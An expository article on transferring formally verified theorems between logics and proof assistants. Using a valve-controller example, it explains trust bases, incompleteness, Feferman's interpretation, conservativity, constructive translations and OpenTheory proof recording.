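# Carrying verified guarantees from one formalism or proof system to another

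## What a verified guarantee consists of

A verified guarantee is a theorem about a system, such as a program or a chip, that somebody has proved in a formal language and a computer program has checked step by step. Engineers use such theorems where testing is not enough, because a theorem can cover every input and not just those somebody tried. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, proved a theorem about xv6, a small operating system kernel of 6,657 lines of C and assembly. The theorem guarantees that if a user types "echo hello world" at the console, the system can output only "hello world" or one of a fixed set of errors. They wrote the proof in a system called Rocq and later moved the whole development to another, Lean.

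A formalism is a formal language with its rules of inference, axioms and definitions. A theorem carried from one formalism to another may not guarantee what the original did. Deciding whether it does requires knowing what the guarantee consists of and which of its parts depend on the formalism.

### A valve routine

A much smaller guarantee is enough to show the parts. A controller sets a valve based on a sensor reading, which is a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). While the reading is above 100, the controller's routine halves it, rounding down. The routine then returns the result as the valve setting. The engineers want a guarantee that, for every input, the routine halts and returns a setting of at most 100.

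They begin by describing the machine mathematically. Let Run(x, n, v) mean that the routine, started on reading x, stops after exactly n steps and returns v. The guarantee is then:

∀x ∃n ∃v (Run(x, n, v) ∧ v ≤ 100)

In words, for every reading x, the routine stops after some number of steps n with a value v that is at most 100. The proof is that the loop must end, because halving a number above 100 makes it smaller and a natural number cannot shrink forever, and that it ends only when the value is at most 100.

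### The parts of the guarantee

The formula itself can be wrong. Suppose an engineer types → ("implies") in place of ∧ ("and"). The new formula is true of every routine, because choosing v = 0 makes "v ≤ 100" true, and therefore the implication too. A kernel would accept a proof of it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of verification tools for zero-knowledge proofs, notes that a proof of a misstated theorem "passes the kernel while establishing nothing", and so counts the theorem statement among the things one has to trust.

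The statement depends on definitions, here of "number", "≤" and "Run", and a definition can mislead. Avigad (2020), in *Foundations*, notes that the common foundations require every term to denote an object, so division must be given some treatment at zero, and that one convenient choice is to set x/0 = 0. Suppose a later version of the routine divides the reading by a calibration factor, and the engineers model the processor's division instruction by this function. If the factor is zero, the theorem then guarantees a setting of 0, which is below 100, but the real processor may stop with an error.

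Axioms are the statements that the formalism accepts without proof. The valve proof needs little beyond induction, but longer developments often assume more. *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026), a mathematics paper with a proof in Lean, gives an unusually complete account of what its guarantee depends on. It lists the three axioms on which Lean's main library, Mathlib, rests, and four further axioms, two of which are results cited from the literature. It also lists Lean's kernel, the compiler and interpreter that run 25 checking programs, and the formal statement with its four short definitions.

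The proof is the only part of a verified guarantee that nobody has to trust or read, because a program checks it. The xv6 proof is about 1.6 million lines long. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had AI agents write much of it and relied on the checker instead of inspecting the result.

That program is a proof assistant, in which people or AI systems write formal proofs. Most of its code helps find proofs and fill in steps. Only a small part, the kernel, decides whether a proof is valid, and it rejects any invalid proof that faulty automation produces. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes two ways to separate the kernel from the rest. In provers that follow an early system called LCF, theorems have their own data type, and the programming language ensures that only the rules of inference can create values of that type. Other provers write out a full justification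 for a separate, simple program to check. The kernel of HOL Light, an LCF-style prover, has about 400 lines of code. The language runtime that executes such a kernel is far larger, with source distributions of roughly 15 to 50 megabytes, and most users assume that it works. Kernels occasionally have bugs, which is one reason to check a theorem in more than one system.

The last component is the fit between the mathematical description and the real machine. Davis and Myreen, following the computer scientist Tony Hoare, distinguish the exact question of whether the program would do the right thing if the machine executed it correctly from the inexact question of whether the physical machine properly implements its instruction set. No proof settles the second question. The risk is practical, since the xv6 project found a bug in the formal description of the RISC-V processor that it had taken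 from the standards body.

The trust base of a guarantee is everything that must be correct for a checked theorem to be believed: the axioms, the definitions, the checker, the runtime and the hardware.

### Three families of logic

Simple type theory, usually called higher-order logic or HOL, gives every expression a type. Numbers, functions from numbers to numbers, and statements each have their own type, and one can quantify over functions and properties as well as numbers. Alonzo Church presented the theory in 1940, and Michael Gordon brought it into proof assistants in the early 1980s to verify hardware. HOL4, HOL Light and Isabelle/HOL use it today. These systems are classical, meaning every statement is either true or false, and they have a choice operator, written ε, which picks some object with a given property if one exists. The types are simple in that they cannot depend on objects,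 as Avigad explains, so there is no type of "settings up to m" with m as a variable.

Dependent type theory lifts that restriction. The settings up to m form a type, and a function from readings to the settings up to 100 has the valve's bound in its type. Statements are also types, and a proof of a statement is a term of that type, so the kernel's main job is to check that a given term has a given type. The kernel also computes as it checks, so it treats 50 + 50 and 100 as the same term without a proof step. This is called conversion, or definitional equality. Rocq (formerly Coq), Lean and Agda are all based on dependent type theory, but they differ in how closely they follow constructive mathematics, where a proof that something exists has to supply a way of constructing it. *Theorem prover Arend* (2026) places Agda closer to constructive mathematics, while Lean comes with the axiom of choice.

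In set theory, every object is a set. The standard axioms, Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with choice (ZFC), are stated in first-order logic, whose quantifiers range over objects and never over properties. Numbers are built from sets, with 0 as the empty set and x ∪ {x} as the successor of x. Each number is the set of all smaller numbers, so "v ≤ 100" means "v is an element of 101". Mizar, Metamath and Isabelle/ZF work this way. ZFC has been the standard foundation of mathematics for over a century. Dependent type theory nevertheless dominates among proof assistants, although *Are Dependent Types in Set Theory Feasible?* (2026) rates systems based on it as typically harder to implement and validate.

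A few provers fit none of the three. ACL2 and its smaller relative Milawa reason about recursive functions in a logic without built-in quantifiers. Milawa accepts a recursive definition only with a proof that the function terminates. Davis and Myreen explain this requirement with the definition f(x) = 1 + f(x), from which one could derive f(0) = 1 + f(0), contradicting the theorem that no a equals 1 + a.

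### What changes with the formalism

| Part | In the valve example | After a change of formalism |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The formula with ∀x ∃n ∃v | New wording in a new language; somebody must confirm that it means the same |
| Definitions | "Number", "≤", "Run" | The target usually has its own versions, built differently |
| Axioms | Induction, plus whatever the library assumes | The target's axioms, which may lack some that the proof uses |
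| Proof | Halving shrinks the reading | Translated step by step, or written afresh |
| Checker | Kernel and runtime | A different kernel and usually a different runtime |
| Fit to the machine | The controller behaves as Run describes | Same controller, but a new written description of it |

Even addition is defined differently in HOL Light and Rocq, as *Aligning HOL-Light and Rocq libraries formally* (Blanqui and Gontard, 2026) shows. HOL Light starts from an infinite type of unspecified individuals, constructs the natural numbers from it, and uses ε to pick an addition function that satisfies 0 + n = n and (m + 1) + n = (m + n) + 1. Rocq defines the natural numbers directly as whatever can be built from zero and a successor operation, and defines addition as a recursive program. A literal translation of the valve theorem from HOL Light would therefore give Rocq users a theorem about HOL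 Light's numbers. Somebody would still have to prove that these match Rocq's own, a step called alignment.

A tool also has to translate the processor description, in the last row of the table, into the new language. This step is easy to overlook because the hardware itself doesn't change, but the tool can have bugs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich report one in the tool that produces the Lean version of their RISC-V description.

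### Models, soundness and consistency

In logic, a model of a set of axioms is a collection of objects and a meaning for each symbol of the language that together make all the axioms true. The natural numbers with ordinary addition and multiplication are the intended, or standard, model of arithmetic.

A system of rules is sound if whatever it derives is true wherever the axioms are true. In symbols, if Γ ⊢ A (there is a proof of A from the axioms Γ), then Γ ⊨ A (A is true in every model of Γ). People also call a theory sound when everything it proves is true in its intended model. A translation is sound if it turns every statement provable in the source into one provable in the target. It is conservative if a translated statement is provable in the target only if the original is provable in the source.

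A theory is consistent if it does not prove a contradiction, written ⊥. Consistency is the minimum requirement, since an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including "the valve setting is at most 100" and its negation. If the rules are sound, any theory with a model is consistent, because ⊥ is true in no model. But a consistent theory can still prove false statements about the natural numbers, and whether that endangers the valve depends on which half of the guarantee is in question.

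### Staying within bounds and halting

The valve guarantee combines two claims:

- Every returned value is at most 100: ∀x ∀n ∀v (Run(x, n, v) → v ≤ 100).
- Every run halts: ∀x ∃n ∃v Run(x, n, v).

A single run in which the routine returns 130 for some reading would refute the bound, which verification engineers call a safety property. They call halting a liveness property, and no finite observation can refute it, because a run that has gone on for a billion steps may stop at the next one.

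The bound alone is weaker than it looks, because a routine that loops forever satisfies it. The xv6 theorem has the same limitation. It covers only safety, so a machine that printed nothing would satisfy it, and the evidence offered that output does appear comes from running the system in an emulator. Engineers can sometimes replace the claim that a routine halts with one that observation could refute. If the sensor delivers readings of at most 32 bits, they can instead prove that the routine halts within 1,000 steps, which a single longer run would refute.

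The two claims also require different amounts of trust in the theory that proves them. For the bound, it is enough that the theory is consistent and includes basic arithmetic. Suppose such a theory proves the bound, but the bound is false. Then some run ends with v above 100. Because that run is finite, the theory can prove by calculation that it happened. This contradicts the bound, so the theory would be inconsistent.

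Consistency is not enough to guarantee that a claim about halting is true. A consistent theory can prove that the routine halts on reading 7 when it actually runs forever, even while proving, for each particular number n, that the routine has not stopped by step n. This produces no contradiction because the theory has non-standard models, in which "infinite" numbers come after all the ordinary ones, and the supposed halting step is one of those. To rule this out, the theory must prove no false statements of the form "there is a number such that…", where a computer could check each candidate number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* calls this stronger condition 1-consistency.

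### What a formalism can prove about itself

Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent formalism with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Formulas and proofs are finite strings of symbols, so one can code them as numbers and describe proofs in arithmetic. For a formalism F, ⌜A⌝ denotes the code of the statement A, and Prov(⌜A⌝) denotes the arithmetical formula "there is a number that codes a proof of A in F". The formula Cons(F), short for ¬Prov(⌜⊥⌝), expresses the consistency of F.

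By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if F is consistent, contains elementary arithmetic, and has axioms that a program can recognise, then F does not prove its own consistency.

F ⊬ Cons(F)

All three families of logic are strong enough for the theorem to apply. Even so, a different formalism may well prove Cons(F). A proof inside F would give little assurance anyway, because an inconsistent F proves every statement, including Cons(F).

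The theorem also yields a consistent theory that is wrong about halting. This theory consists of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the natural numbers) plus an axiom stating that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, this theory is too, because otherwise Peano arithmetic would prove its own consistency. But it proves that a program searching for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic will eventually find one and halt, although the program never does.

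Martin Löb's theorem of 1955 concerns a more general kind of self-trust. A reflection principle is a statement of the form "if this sentence is provable in the system, then it is true", or Prov(⌜A⌝) → A. One might expect F to prove all of these about itself. Löb showed that F proves such a statement only when it already proves A:

if F ⊢ Prov(⌜A⌝) → A, then F ⊢ A

F can also prove a version of Löb's theorem about itself: F ⊢ Prov(⌜Prov(⌜A⌝) → A⌝) → Prov(⌜A⌝). Löb's theorem yields Gödel's second theorem when A is ⊥, since Prov(⌜⊥⌝) → ⊥ is another way of writing Cons(F).

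Both results depend on how one writes "provable" in arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* lists the three conditions that Löb used:

1. If F ⊢ A, then F ⊢ Prov(⌜A⌝).
2. F ⊢ Prov(⌜A → B⌝) → (Prov(⌜A⌝) → Prov(⌜B⌝)).
3. F ⊢ Prov(⌜A⌝) → Prov(⌜Prov(⌜A⌝)⌝).

The ordinary definition of provability meets these conditions. J. Barkley Rosser found an artificial definition that picks out the same theorems when F is consistent, yet F can prove its own "consistency" when it is stated using that definition. So two formulas can agree on every case and still differ in what F can prove about them.

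Let A be the valve guarantee. By Löb's theorem, F proves "if A is provable in F, then A" only if F already proves A. The engineers therefore can't establish this implication inside F, and use it to accept A when another program reports having found an F-proof, unless A is already provable in F. A different formalism can prove every reflection principle for F, but it then also proves Cons(F), so it has to assume something that F does not.

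## Deciding what a translation must preserve

To move the valve guarantee to another formalism, we first need a translation, a rule that turns each statement A of the source S into a statement τ(A) of the target T. A kernel can confirm that T proves τ(A), but whether τ(A) still guarantees anything about the valve depends on what else the translation preserves. The requirements are weaker for the bound than for halting.

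Logicians classify such claims by their quantifiers. The bound is a Π₁ statement because it begins with "for all" and a computer can check each case. "The routine halts on reading 7" is a Σ₁ statement because it means that there is a step at which the routine halts. The full guarantee is that for every reading there is such a step, so it has a "for all" followed by a "there is" and is a Π₂ statement.

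### Sound and conservative translations

Blanqui and Vaishnav (2026), in *Encoding Lean's Type Theory in Dedukti*, define soundness and conservativity for type theories, where a proof of a statement A is a term t of type A. The context Γ lists the symbols and assumptions in force, and |Γ| and ‖A‖ are the translations of Γ and A. A translation is sound if

(∃t, Γ ⊢ₛ t : A) ⟹ (∃u, |Γ| ⊢ₜ u : ‖A‖)

and conservative if the converse holds. Without the proof terms, soundness means that S ⊢ A implies T ⊢ τ(A), and conservativity that T ⊢ τ(A) implies S ⊢ A.

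For their own encoding of a large part of Lean, Blanqui and Vaishnav prove soundness and expect conservativity to follow from earlier results.

Engineers who have a proof in S and want a theorem in T need soundness. Conservativity matters when somebody proves τ(A) in T, perhaps because T has better automation, and wants to rely on A in S. It also matters for trust. If T has stronger axioms than S, a person who accepts only the axioms of S can still accept A on the strength of the proof in T, because a proof in S must exist. (For the same reason, conservativity can serve as a test for a new checker that accepts more than the old one.)

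Neither soundness nor conservativity guarantees that τ(A) resembles A. Translating every statement as "0 = 0" is sound, and translating every statement as ⊥ is conservative if T is consistent. Practical translations avoid these extremes by keeping some of the logical structure, for example by translating "not A" as "not τ(A)" and ⊥ as itself. If a sound translation keeps ⊥ as itself, then S is consistent whenever T is, because if S proved ⊥, T would prove it too.

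### Interpretations

For theories in first-order logic, the usual kind of translation is an interpretation, which Alfred Tarski, Andrzej Mostowski and Raphael Robinson studied systematically in *Undecidable Theories* (1953). Joosten (2016), in *Characterizations of interpretability in bounded arithmetic*, gives the definition in detail. To interpret S in T, one chooses a formula δ(x) of T, which picks out the objects that will stand in for the objects of S. One also chooses a formula of T for each relation symbol of S. The translation leaves "and", "not" and the other connectives alone and restricts the quantifiers to the chosen objects:

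- τ(∀x A) = ∀x (δ(x) → τ(A))
- τ(∃x A) = ∃x (δ(x) ∧ τ(A))

The translation τ from S to T is an interpretation if T proves the translation of every axiom of S. T then also proves the translation of every theorem of S, because a proof of A from the axioms of S can be converted, step by step, into a proof of τ(A) from the translated axioms. Every interpretation is therefore a sound translation.

Set theory interprets Peano arithmetic (PA) in this way. Let δ(x) mean that x is one of the sets that serve as numbers. With "v ∈ 101" for "v ≤ 100", as before, the valve guarantee becomes:

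∀x (δ(x) → ∃n (δ(n) ∧ ∃v (δ(v) ∧ τ(Run(x, n, v)) ∧ v ∈ 101)))

An interpretation also turns each model M of T into a model of S, written M^τ. The objects of M^τ are the objects of M that satisfy δ, and the chosen formulas define how the symbols of S apply to them. A statement A is true in M^τ exactly when τ(A) is true in M.

Arana (2022), in *Meaning and Interpretation in Mathematics*, compares an interpretation to a dictionary that preserves provability, and asks whether it also preserves meaning. His example is hyperbolic geometry, which can be interpreted in Euclidean geometry by matching straight lines with geodesics on a curved surface, the pseudosphere. Engler (2018), in *Does relative interpretation preserve meaning?*, attributes to the philosopher Crispin Wright the argument that interpretations preserve meaning because the meaning of a statement is its use, its use in mathematics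 is in proofs, and interpretations preserve provability. A 1960 theorem by Solomon Feferman provides a counterexample.

### Feferman's example

Let H be the statement that a search for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic (PA) eventually halts, or equivalently, that PA is inconsistent. PA + H is the earlier example of a consistent theory that is wrong about halting. Feferman proved that PA interprets PA + H, so there is a translation τ, sound in the sense above, for which PA proves τ(H).

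Joosten's proof first shows that PA already proves every Π₁ statement that PA + H proves. Suppose PA + H proves a Π₁ statement P.

1. Then PA ⊢ H → P.
2. Now reason inside PA. Suppose that P is provable in PA but false. A false Π₁ statement has a counterexample that a finite calculation can verify, so PA proves ¬P as well. PA is then inconsistent, which is what H states, and P follows by step 1. This contradicts the supposition that P is false.
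3. Hence PA ⊢ Prov(⌜P⌝) → P, and by Löb's theorem PA ⊢ P.

The interpretation uses a trick of Feferman's. Like every extension of PA by finitely many axioms, PA + H proves the consistency of each finite part of itself. Those consistency statements are Π₁, so PA proves them too. Feferman redescribed the axioms of PA + H, counting an axiom only if the axioms up to that point are consistent. PA proves that the theory with these axioms is consistent, so PA can define a model of it, using names as the objects. Every axiom does in fact pass the test, so the model satisfies all of PA + H. The new description picks out the same axioms as the original, but PA can prove more about it, as with Rosser's definition of provability.

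PA can prove τ(H) without error because τ has changed what "number" means. Joosten shows how the translated numbers relate to the original ones. If T has full induction (induction for every formula in its language), it can define a function f from its own numbers to the translated ones that sends 0 to the translated 0, and x + 1 to f(x) plus the translated 1. T proves by induction that f is defined on every number, respects addition and multiplication, and has values that form an initial segment of the translated numbers. But f need not reach all of them. In Feferman's example, the translated numbers form a non-standard model, and the supposed halting step is one of its "infinite" numbers, so τ(H) is true but does not mean that the search halts.

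The translation does additional damage even though PA + H was already wrong, because the translated statement is now a theorem of PA, which most people trust. An auditor could confirm that the target theory is trustworthy and that its kernel accepts the proof. If the auditor then read τ(H) as a claim about halting, they would believe something false.

Engler notes that the counterexample also works for conservative interpretations, which logicians call faithful. Engler also argues that no interpretation of PA + H in PA preserves the meaning of H. If one did, τ(H) would express the inconsistency of PA, and PA would prove τ(H) ↔ Prov(⌜⊥⌝). Since PA proves τ(H), it would then prove its own inconsistency, which it doesn't.

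The translation does preserve the bound. Suppose S proves that no run of the valve routine returns more than 100. T then proves this for all the translated numbers, including the initial segment that f reaches. That segment is an exact copy of T's own numbers, and checking a particular run gives the same result in both. So T also proves the bound for its own numbers. Joosten shows that the same holds for every Π₁ theorem of S. Safety properties therefore survive any interpretation in a theory with full induction, even one that distorts the numbers as Feferman's does.

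### The condition that blocks the example

For halting, T must also prove that the translated numbers are its own numbers under another description. Since f already exists when T has full induction, what remains is to prove that it reaches every translated number:

T ⊢ ∀y (δ(y) → ∃x f(x) = y)

Here x ranges over T's own numbers. This is what Friedman and Visser (2025) call an i-isomorphism in *When Bi-interpretability implies Synonymy*. Two interpretations in T are i-isomorphic if T can define a function between their objects and prove that it is an isomorphism, meaning a one-to-one match that preserves all the relations. Here the function matches the translated numbers with T's own numbers.

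Once T proves the condition, it also proves τ(A) ↔ A for every arithmetical statement A, so the translated halting theorem yields the ordinary one. Feferman's interpretation can't meet the condition, because if PA proved it, PA could derive H from τ(H) and would again prove its own inconsistency. The interpretation of PA in set theory meets the condition trivially, because the sets that δ picks out are the ones set theory normally uses as numbers. Meeting it between proof assistants takes work, such as aligning HOL Light's natural numbers with Rocq's.

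According to *Rigid Theories* (2026), PA has infinitely many interpretations in itself, and for any two of them, some sentence has translations that PA does not prove equivalent. A claim to have moved a guarantee should therefore specify the interpretation, not just show that one exists, and include a proof that the condition holds for it.

### Bi-interpretability

PA and PA + H are mutually interpretable, meaning that each interprets the other. (PA + H interprets PA by leaving everything unchanged.) Bi-interpretability also requires that translating from either theory to the other and back produce a copy of the original objects. Each theory must be able to define an isomorphism between its own objects and that copy, and prove that it is one. Friedman and Visser give PA and a suitable theory of finite sets as an example of bi-interpretable theories.

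This would exclude Feferman's example immediately. Albert Visser proved that two extensions of PA in the same language are bi-interpretable only if they have the same theorems, as Enayat reports in *Variations on a Visserian Theme* (2017). Enayat proved the same for the set theory ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. *Tightness and solidity in fragments of Peano Arithmetic* (2025) gives ZF and ZFC + GCH as a well-known example of theories that are mutually interpretable but not bi-interpretable. GCH is the generalised continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets.

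However, bi-interpretability is a stronger condition than transferring a single guarantee requires. Moving the valve theorem from PA to ZF is harmless, even though PA does not interpret ZF and the two theories are therefore not bi-interpretable. ZF proves the Π₁ statement Cons(PA), so if PA interpreted ZF, PA would also prove Cons(PA), contradicting Gödel's second theorem.

Bi-interpretability also doesn't guarantee that a translated theorem makes the same claim about the system being verified, which engineers need. *Tightness and solidity in fragments of Peano Arithmetic* points out that bi-interpretable theories can contradict each other. Suppose one theory's only axiom is "every valve is open" and another's is "no valve is open". Translating "open" as "not open" in both directions turns each axiom into a theorem of the other theory, and translating twice restores the original meaning.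 The translation preserves provability exactly in both directions, but it reverses the claim about the valves.

Bi-interpretability is more useful for comparing whole theories as mathematics. Friedman and Visser list properties that it preserves, such as whether finitely many axioms suffice. They also discuss synonymy, a stricter relation in which translating there and back must return the original objects and relations instead of a copy. The valve theories are also synonymous, so even synonymy does not settle what "open" refers to.

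### Truth under a change of notation

Joseph Goguen and Rod Burstall approached the problem through models instead of proofs. Computer scientists were using more and more logics, and theorem provers tended to have their own. In *Institutions*, they introduced the institution as a general definition of a logical system. An institution has vocabularies (called signatures), sentences and models for each vocabulary, and a relation that determines which sentences are true in which models. This relation must remain consistent when the notation changes.

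A change of notation φ from a vocabulary Σ to a vocabulary Σ′ works in two directions. It translates each old sentence s into a new sentence Sen(φ)(s), and it turns each model M′ of the new vocabulary into a model Mod(φ)(M′) of the old one. The requirement, known as the satisfaction condition, appears in *On the Morphisms and Transformations of Tsuyoshi Fujiwara* (2012) in essentially this form:

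M′ ⊨ Sen(φ)(s) if and only if Mod(φ)(M′) ⊨ s

Suppose the manufacturer's new documentation replaces the word "setting" with "position" and adds a word for temperature. A model of the new vocabulary describes a controller's positions and temperatures. Dropping the temperatures and calling the positions settings again gives a model of the old vocabulary. The satisfaction condition then requires "every position is at most 100" to be true in the full model exactly when "every setting is at most 100" is true in the reduced one.

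Interpretations, including Feferman's, obey an equivalence of the same form, since τ(A) is true in M exactly when A is true in M^τ. If M is the ordinary natural numbers, Feferman's M^τ is a non-standard model, and τ(H) is true in M because H is true in M^τ. The equivalence therefore transfers a guarantee about the real system only if the translation takes the intended model of the target back to the intended model of the source. Neither example does this, because Feferman's interpretation adds numbers and the valve translation swaps open and closed.

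A kernel can check this for numbers through the provable isomorphism, but for words such as "open", which refer to physical things, a person has to compare the two descriptions with the controller.

### Halting in constructive logic

A translation into a constructive system can weaken a claim about halting even if it leaves the numbers unchanged. Heyting arithmetic (HA) has the same axioms as PA but uses constructive logic, which lacks the general law "A or not A". Let Halt(x, n) mean that the routine, started on reading x, halts at step n. A proof in PA can show ∃n Halt(7, n) by assuming that the routine runs forever on reading 7 and deriving a contradiction. In constructive logic, this argument shows only that the routine cannot run forever, and doesn't provide a step at which it halts.

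The double-negation translation, due to Gödel and Gerhard Gentzen, turns proofs in PA into proofs in HA. *On the Limits of Recursive Characterizations in the Refined A-Translation* (2026) gives its rules, where Aᴺ is the translation of A:

| Original | Translation |
|---|---|
| P, an atomic formula other than ⊥ | ¬¬P |
| ⊥ | ⊥ |
| A ∧ B, A → B, ∀x A | The same, with the parts translated |
| A ∨ B | ¬(¬Aᴺ ∧ ¬Bᴺ) |
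| ∃x A | ¬∀x ¬Aᴺ |

If PA proves A, then HA proves Aᴺ, a theorem that *Computational Interpretations of Markov's principle* (2016) states for every arithmetical formula. If we treat Halt(7, n) as atomic, the rules turn ∃n Halt(7, n) into ¬∀n ¬¬¬Halt(7, n). Three negations are equivalent to one even in constructive logic, so this simplifies to:

¬∀n ¬Halt(7, n)

In words, it is not the case that the routine fails to halt at every step. A classical reader would conclude that the routine halts, but constructively this is the weaker claim that the routine cannot run forever.

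The translation is sound and leaves the numbers unchanged. It is also conservative, because any proof of Aᴺ in HA is also a proof in PA, and PA proves that Aᴺ and A are equivalent. It therefore passes all the tests described so far, but it still loses the constructive content of "there is".

Harvey Friedman showed how to recover that content for halting claims. *When Agda met Vampire* (2026) sets out his argument, which replaces every atomic formula B, including ⊥, with B ∨ C, where C can be any formula. If HA proves a formula, it also proves the result of this replacement, provided no free variable of C becomes bound. For a halting claim, φ is ∃n Halt(x, n), where Halt(x, n) is written as an equation f(x, n) = 0 and a simple program computes f.

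1. Suppose PA proves φ. By the double-negation translation, HA proves ¬¬φ, or (φ → ⊥) → ⊥.
2. Make the replacement with φ itself as C. Then ⊥ becomes ⊥ ∨ φ, which is equivalent to φ. The formula φ becomes ∃n (f(x, n) = 0 ∨ φ), which is equivalent to φ ∨ φ.
3. HA therefore proves ((φ ∨ φ) → φ) → φ.
4. The part in the outer brackets is trivially provable, so HA proves φ.

Since x was arbitrary, HA proves that the routine halts on every reading. The proof is constructive, so one can extract from it a program that computes a halting step from the reading. The argument covers the whole valve guarantee, because a single number can code both n and v. In general, PA and HA prove the same Π₂ statements, and according to *Strictly Positive Fragments of the Provability Logic of Heyting Arithmetic* (2023), HA itself proves this. Someone who accepts only constructive reasoning can therefore accept the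 transfer.

The method does not work for all statements. PA proves that every program either halts or runs forever, because this is an instance of "A or not A". HA does not prove it, since one could turn a constructive proof of it into a program that decides which programs halt, and Alan Turing showed that no such program exists.

*When Agda met Vampire* uses a related argument to bring proofs from Vampire, a classical automated prover, into the constructive proof assistant Agda. Here the user supplies the axioms, so the method has to restrict them. It works when they are Horn clauses, which are rules of the form "if these atomic facts hold, then so does this one".

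Where no such method applies, a translator can at least mark the difference. *A Modular Construction of Type Theories* (Blanqui, Dowek and colleagues, 2023) puts constructive and classical connectives in the same language under different symbols, and defines the classical ones with double negations. A reader can then tell whether "there is" in a translated theorem is constructive or classical.

### Conservative extensions

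Conservativity is easiest to see when T only adds axioms or vocabulary to S and the translation leaves statements unchanged. If conservativity holds in this case, logicians call T a conservative extension of S. Often it holds only for a certain class of statements.

A standard example is ACA₀, a theory of numbers and sets of numbers. It adds to PA the axiom that every formula quantifying only over numbers defines a set, and it states induction for sets. *Proof Theory* (2017) notes that a short argument about models shows that ACA₀ is conservative over PA. If PA does not prove an arithmetical statement A, then A is false in some model of PA. We can turn this model into a model of ACA₀ by adding, as its sets, the collections of its numbers defined by formulas that quantify only over numbers and may mention particular numbers. The numbers stay the same, so A is still false, and ACA₀ does not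 prove A either. Engineers can therefore use sets of readings to prove the valve guarantee in ACA₀, and somebody who trusts only PA can accept the result, because a proof in PA must exist, although it may be much longer.

Adding the axiom of choice to ZF gives ZFC, which proves many more statements about infinite sets but the same arithmetical statements. The proof uses Gödel's constructible sets, which are built in stages. Each stage adds only the sets that a formula defines from the stage before. ZF proves that the constructible sets satisfy each axiom of ZFC, so restricting every quantifier to them gives an interpretation τ of ZFC in ZF. ZF also proves that every natural number is constructible, so τ leaves the numbers unchanged, and ZF proves τ(A) ↔ A for every arithmetical A. If ZFC proves such an A, then ZF proves τ(A), and therefore A.

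The constructible sets also satisfy GCH, so the same argument shows that ZFC + GCH adds no arithmetical theorems to ZF. The two theories are not bi-interpretable, but a valve guarantee can move between them safely because the interpretation keeps the natural numbers fixed.

Some conservativity results cover exactly the class of statements a guarantee needs. *Proof Theory* lists two theories, IΣ₁ and WKL₀, that are conservative for Π₂ statements over primitive recursive arithmetic, a much weaker theory than PA. IΣ₁ is PA with induction only for Σ₁ formulas, and WKL₀ also has axioms about sets. The valve guarantee is a Π₂ statement, so if either theory proves it, primitive recursive arithmetic proves it too.

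Conservativity reduces the number of axioms that must be trusted, but it does not show that the remaining axioms are true. For example, if H is the false axiom that the search for a contradiction in PA halts, any conservative extension of PA + H still proves H.

The following table matches each kind of guarantee, or intended use of one, with the property that its translation needs.

| Guarantee or use | Property required |
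|---|---|
| Every output stays within a bound (Π₁) | An interpretation in a theory with full induction |
| The routine halts on every reading (Π₂) | An interpretation, plus a proof in the target that the translated numbers are its own |
| A constructive version of a classical halting theorem | The double-negation translation followed by Friedman's replacement |
| A theorem proved in the target, for use in the source | Conservativity for a class of statements that includes the theorem |
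| A whole theory, for study as mathematics | Bi-interpretability, or synonymy if the objects must stay identical |
| A claim about physical parts, such as "the valve is open" | A sound translation that takes the target's intended model back to the source's, which a person has to confirm |

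## Moving proofs between provers that share a logic

A transfer is simplest when the source and the target have the same logic, because the translation then only has to change names. HOL Light, HOL4 and ProofPower all implement Church's simple type theory, extended with type variables so that one theorem about lists can cover lists of every type. They differ in their libraries and proof tools. HOL Light has a library for complex analysis, HOL4 for probability theory, and ProofPower for the specification language Z. Moving any of these by hand means restating the theorems and proving them again with different tools. Joe Hurd and Rob Arthan started the OpenTheory project in 2004 to automate this work. Hurd had come to theorem proving by porting the real numbers from HOL Light to HOL4 by hand, and Arthan works on ProofPower.

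### Recording a proof

In an LCF-style prover, only the kernel can create theorems, but it usually keeps no record of how it created them. Every proof tool eventually calls the kernel's functions for primitive inferences, the smallest steps the logic allows. In *OpenTheory* (2009), Hurd modified these functions in HOL Light so that they also write their arguments and results to a file. The file doesn't depend on HOL Light's proof tools. Another prover can repeat the steps even if its primitive rules differ slightly, because it can derive HOL Light's rules from its own. Such files also help preserve old proofs. Hurd and Arthan warn in *Portable Higher Order Logic Proofs* that proofs tied to a particular prover's implementation "bit-rot at an alarming rate".

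OpenTheory calls such a file an article. It is a program for a simple virtual machine with a stack, a dictionary, a list of assumptions and a list of theorems. Most commands take their arguments from the top of the stack and put their result there. The dictionary stores objects under numeric keys, so the article can reuse a large term without rebuilding it.

The first articles still depended on each prover's own rules. In *The OpenTheory Standard Theory Library* (2011), Hurd replaced these with ten standard commands, eight for rules of inference and two for defining new constants and types. For example, refl produces ⊢ t = t for any term t, and eqMp derives ⊢ ψ from ⊢ φ = ψ and ⊢ φ, where = between statements means "if and only if". In 2014, *Version 6 of the OpenTheory article file format standard* added shortcuts for three common combinations of rules, including sym, which turns ⊢ φ = ψ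 into ⊢ ψ = φ.

### One theorem from export to import

The proof of ⊢ true is short enough to follow in full. These provers define "true" as the statement (λp. p) = (λp. p), where λp. p is the function that returns its argument unchanged, so proving ⊢ true means proving that this function equals itself. The table lists the main commands of one possible article, leaving out those that build the terms.

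| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| axiom | Puts ⊢ true = ((λp. p) = (λp. p)) on the stack and adds it to the list of assumptions |
| sym | Turns it into ⊢ ((λp. p) = (λp. p)) = true |
| refl | Puts ⊢ (λp. p) = (λp. p) on top |
| eqMp | Combines the two theorems into ⊢ true |
| thm | Moves ⊢ true to the list of theorems |

To import the article, HOL4 runs the same commands and calls its own kernel for each inference. The importer matches the article's "true" to HOL4's own constant, and HOL4's definition of that constant supplies the assumption. HOL4's kernel has then proved a theorem about that constant. The user does not have to trust HOL Light or the importer for the proof, because an error in the file either stops the import or leads to a different statement, which HOL4 has also proved. The user still has to read the statement and the list of assumptions.

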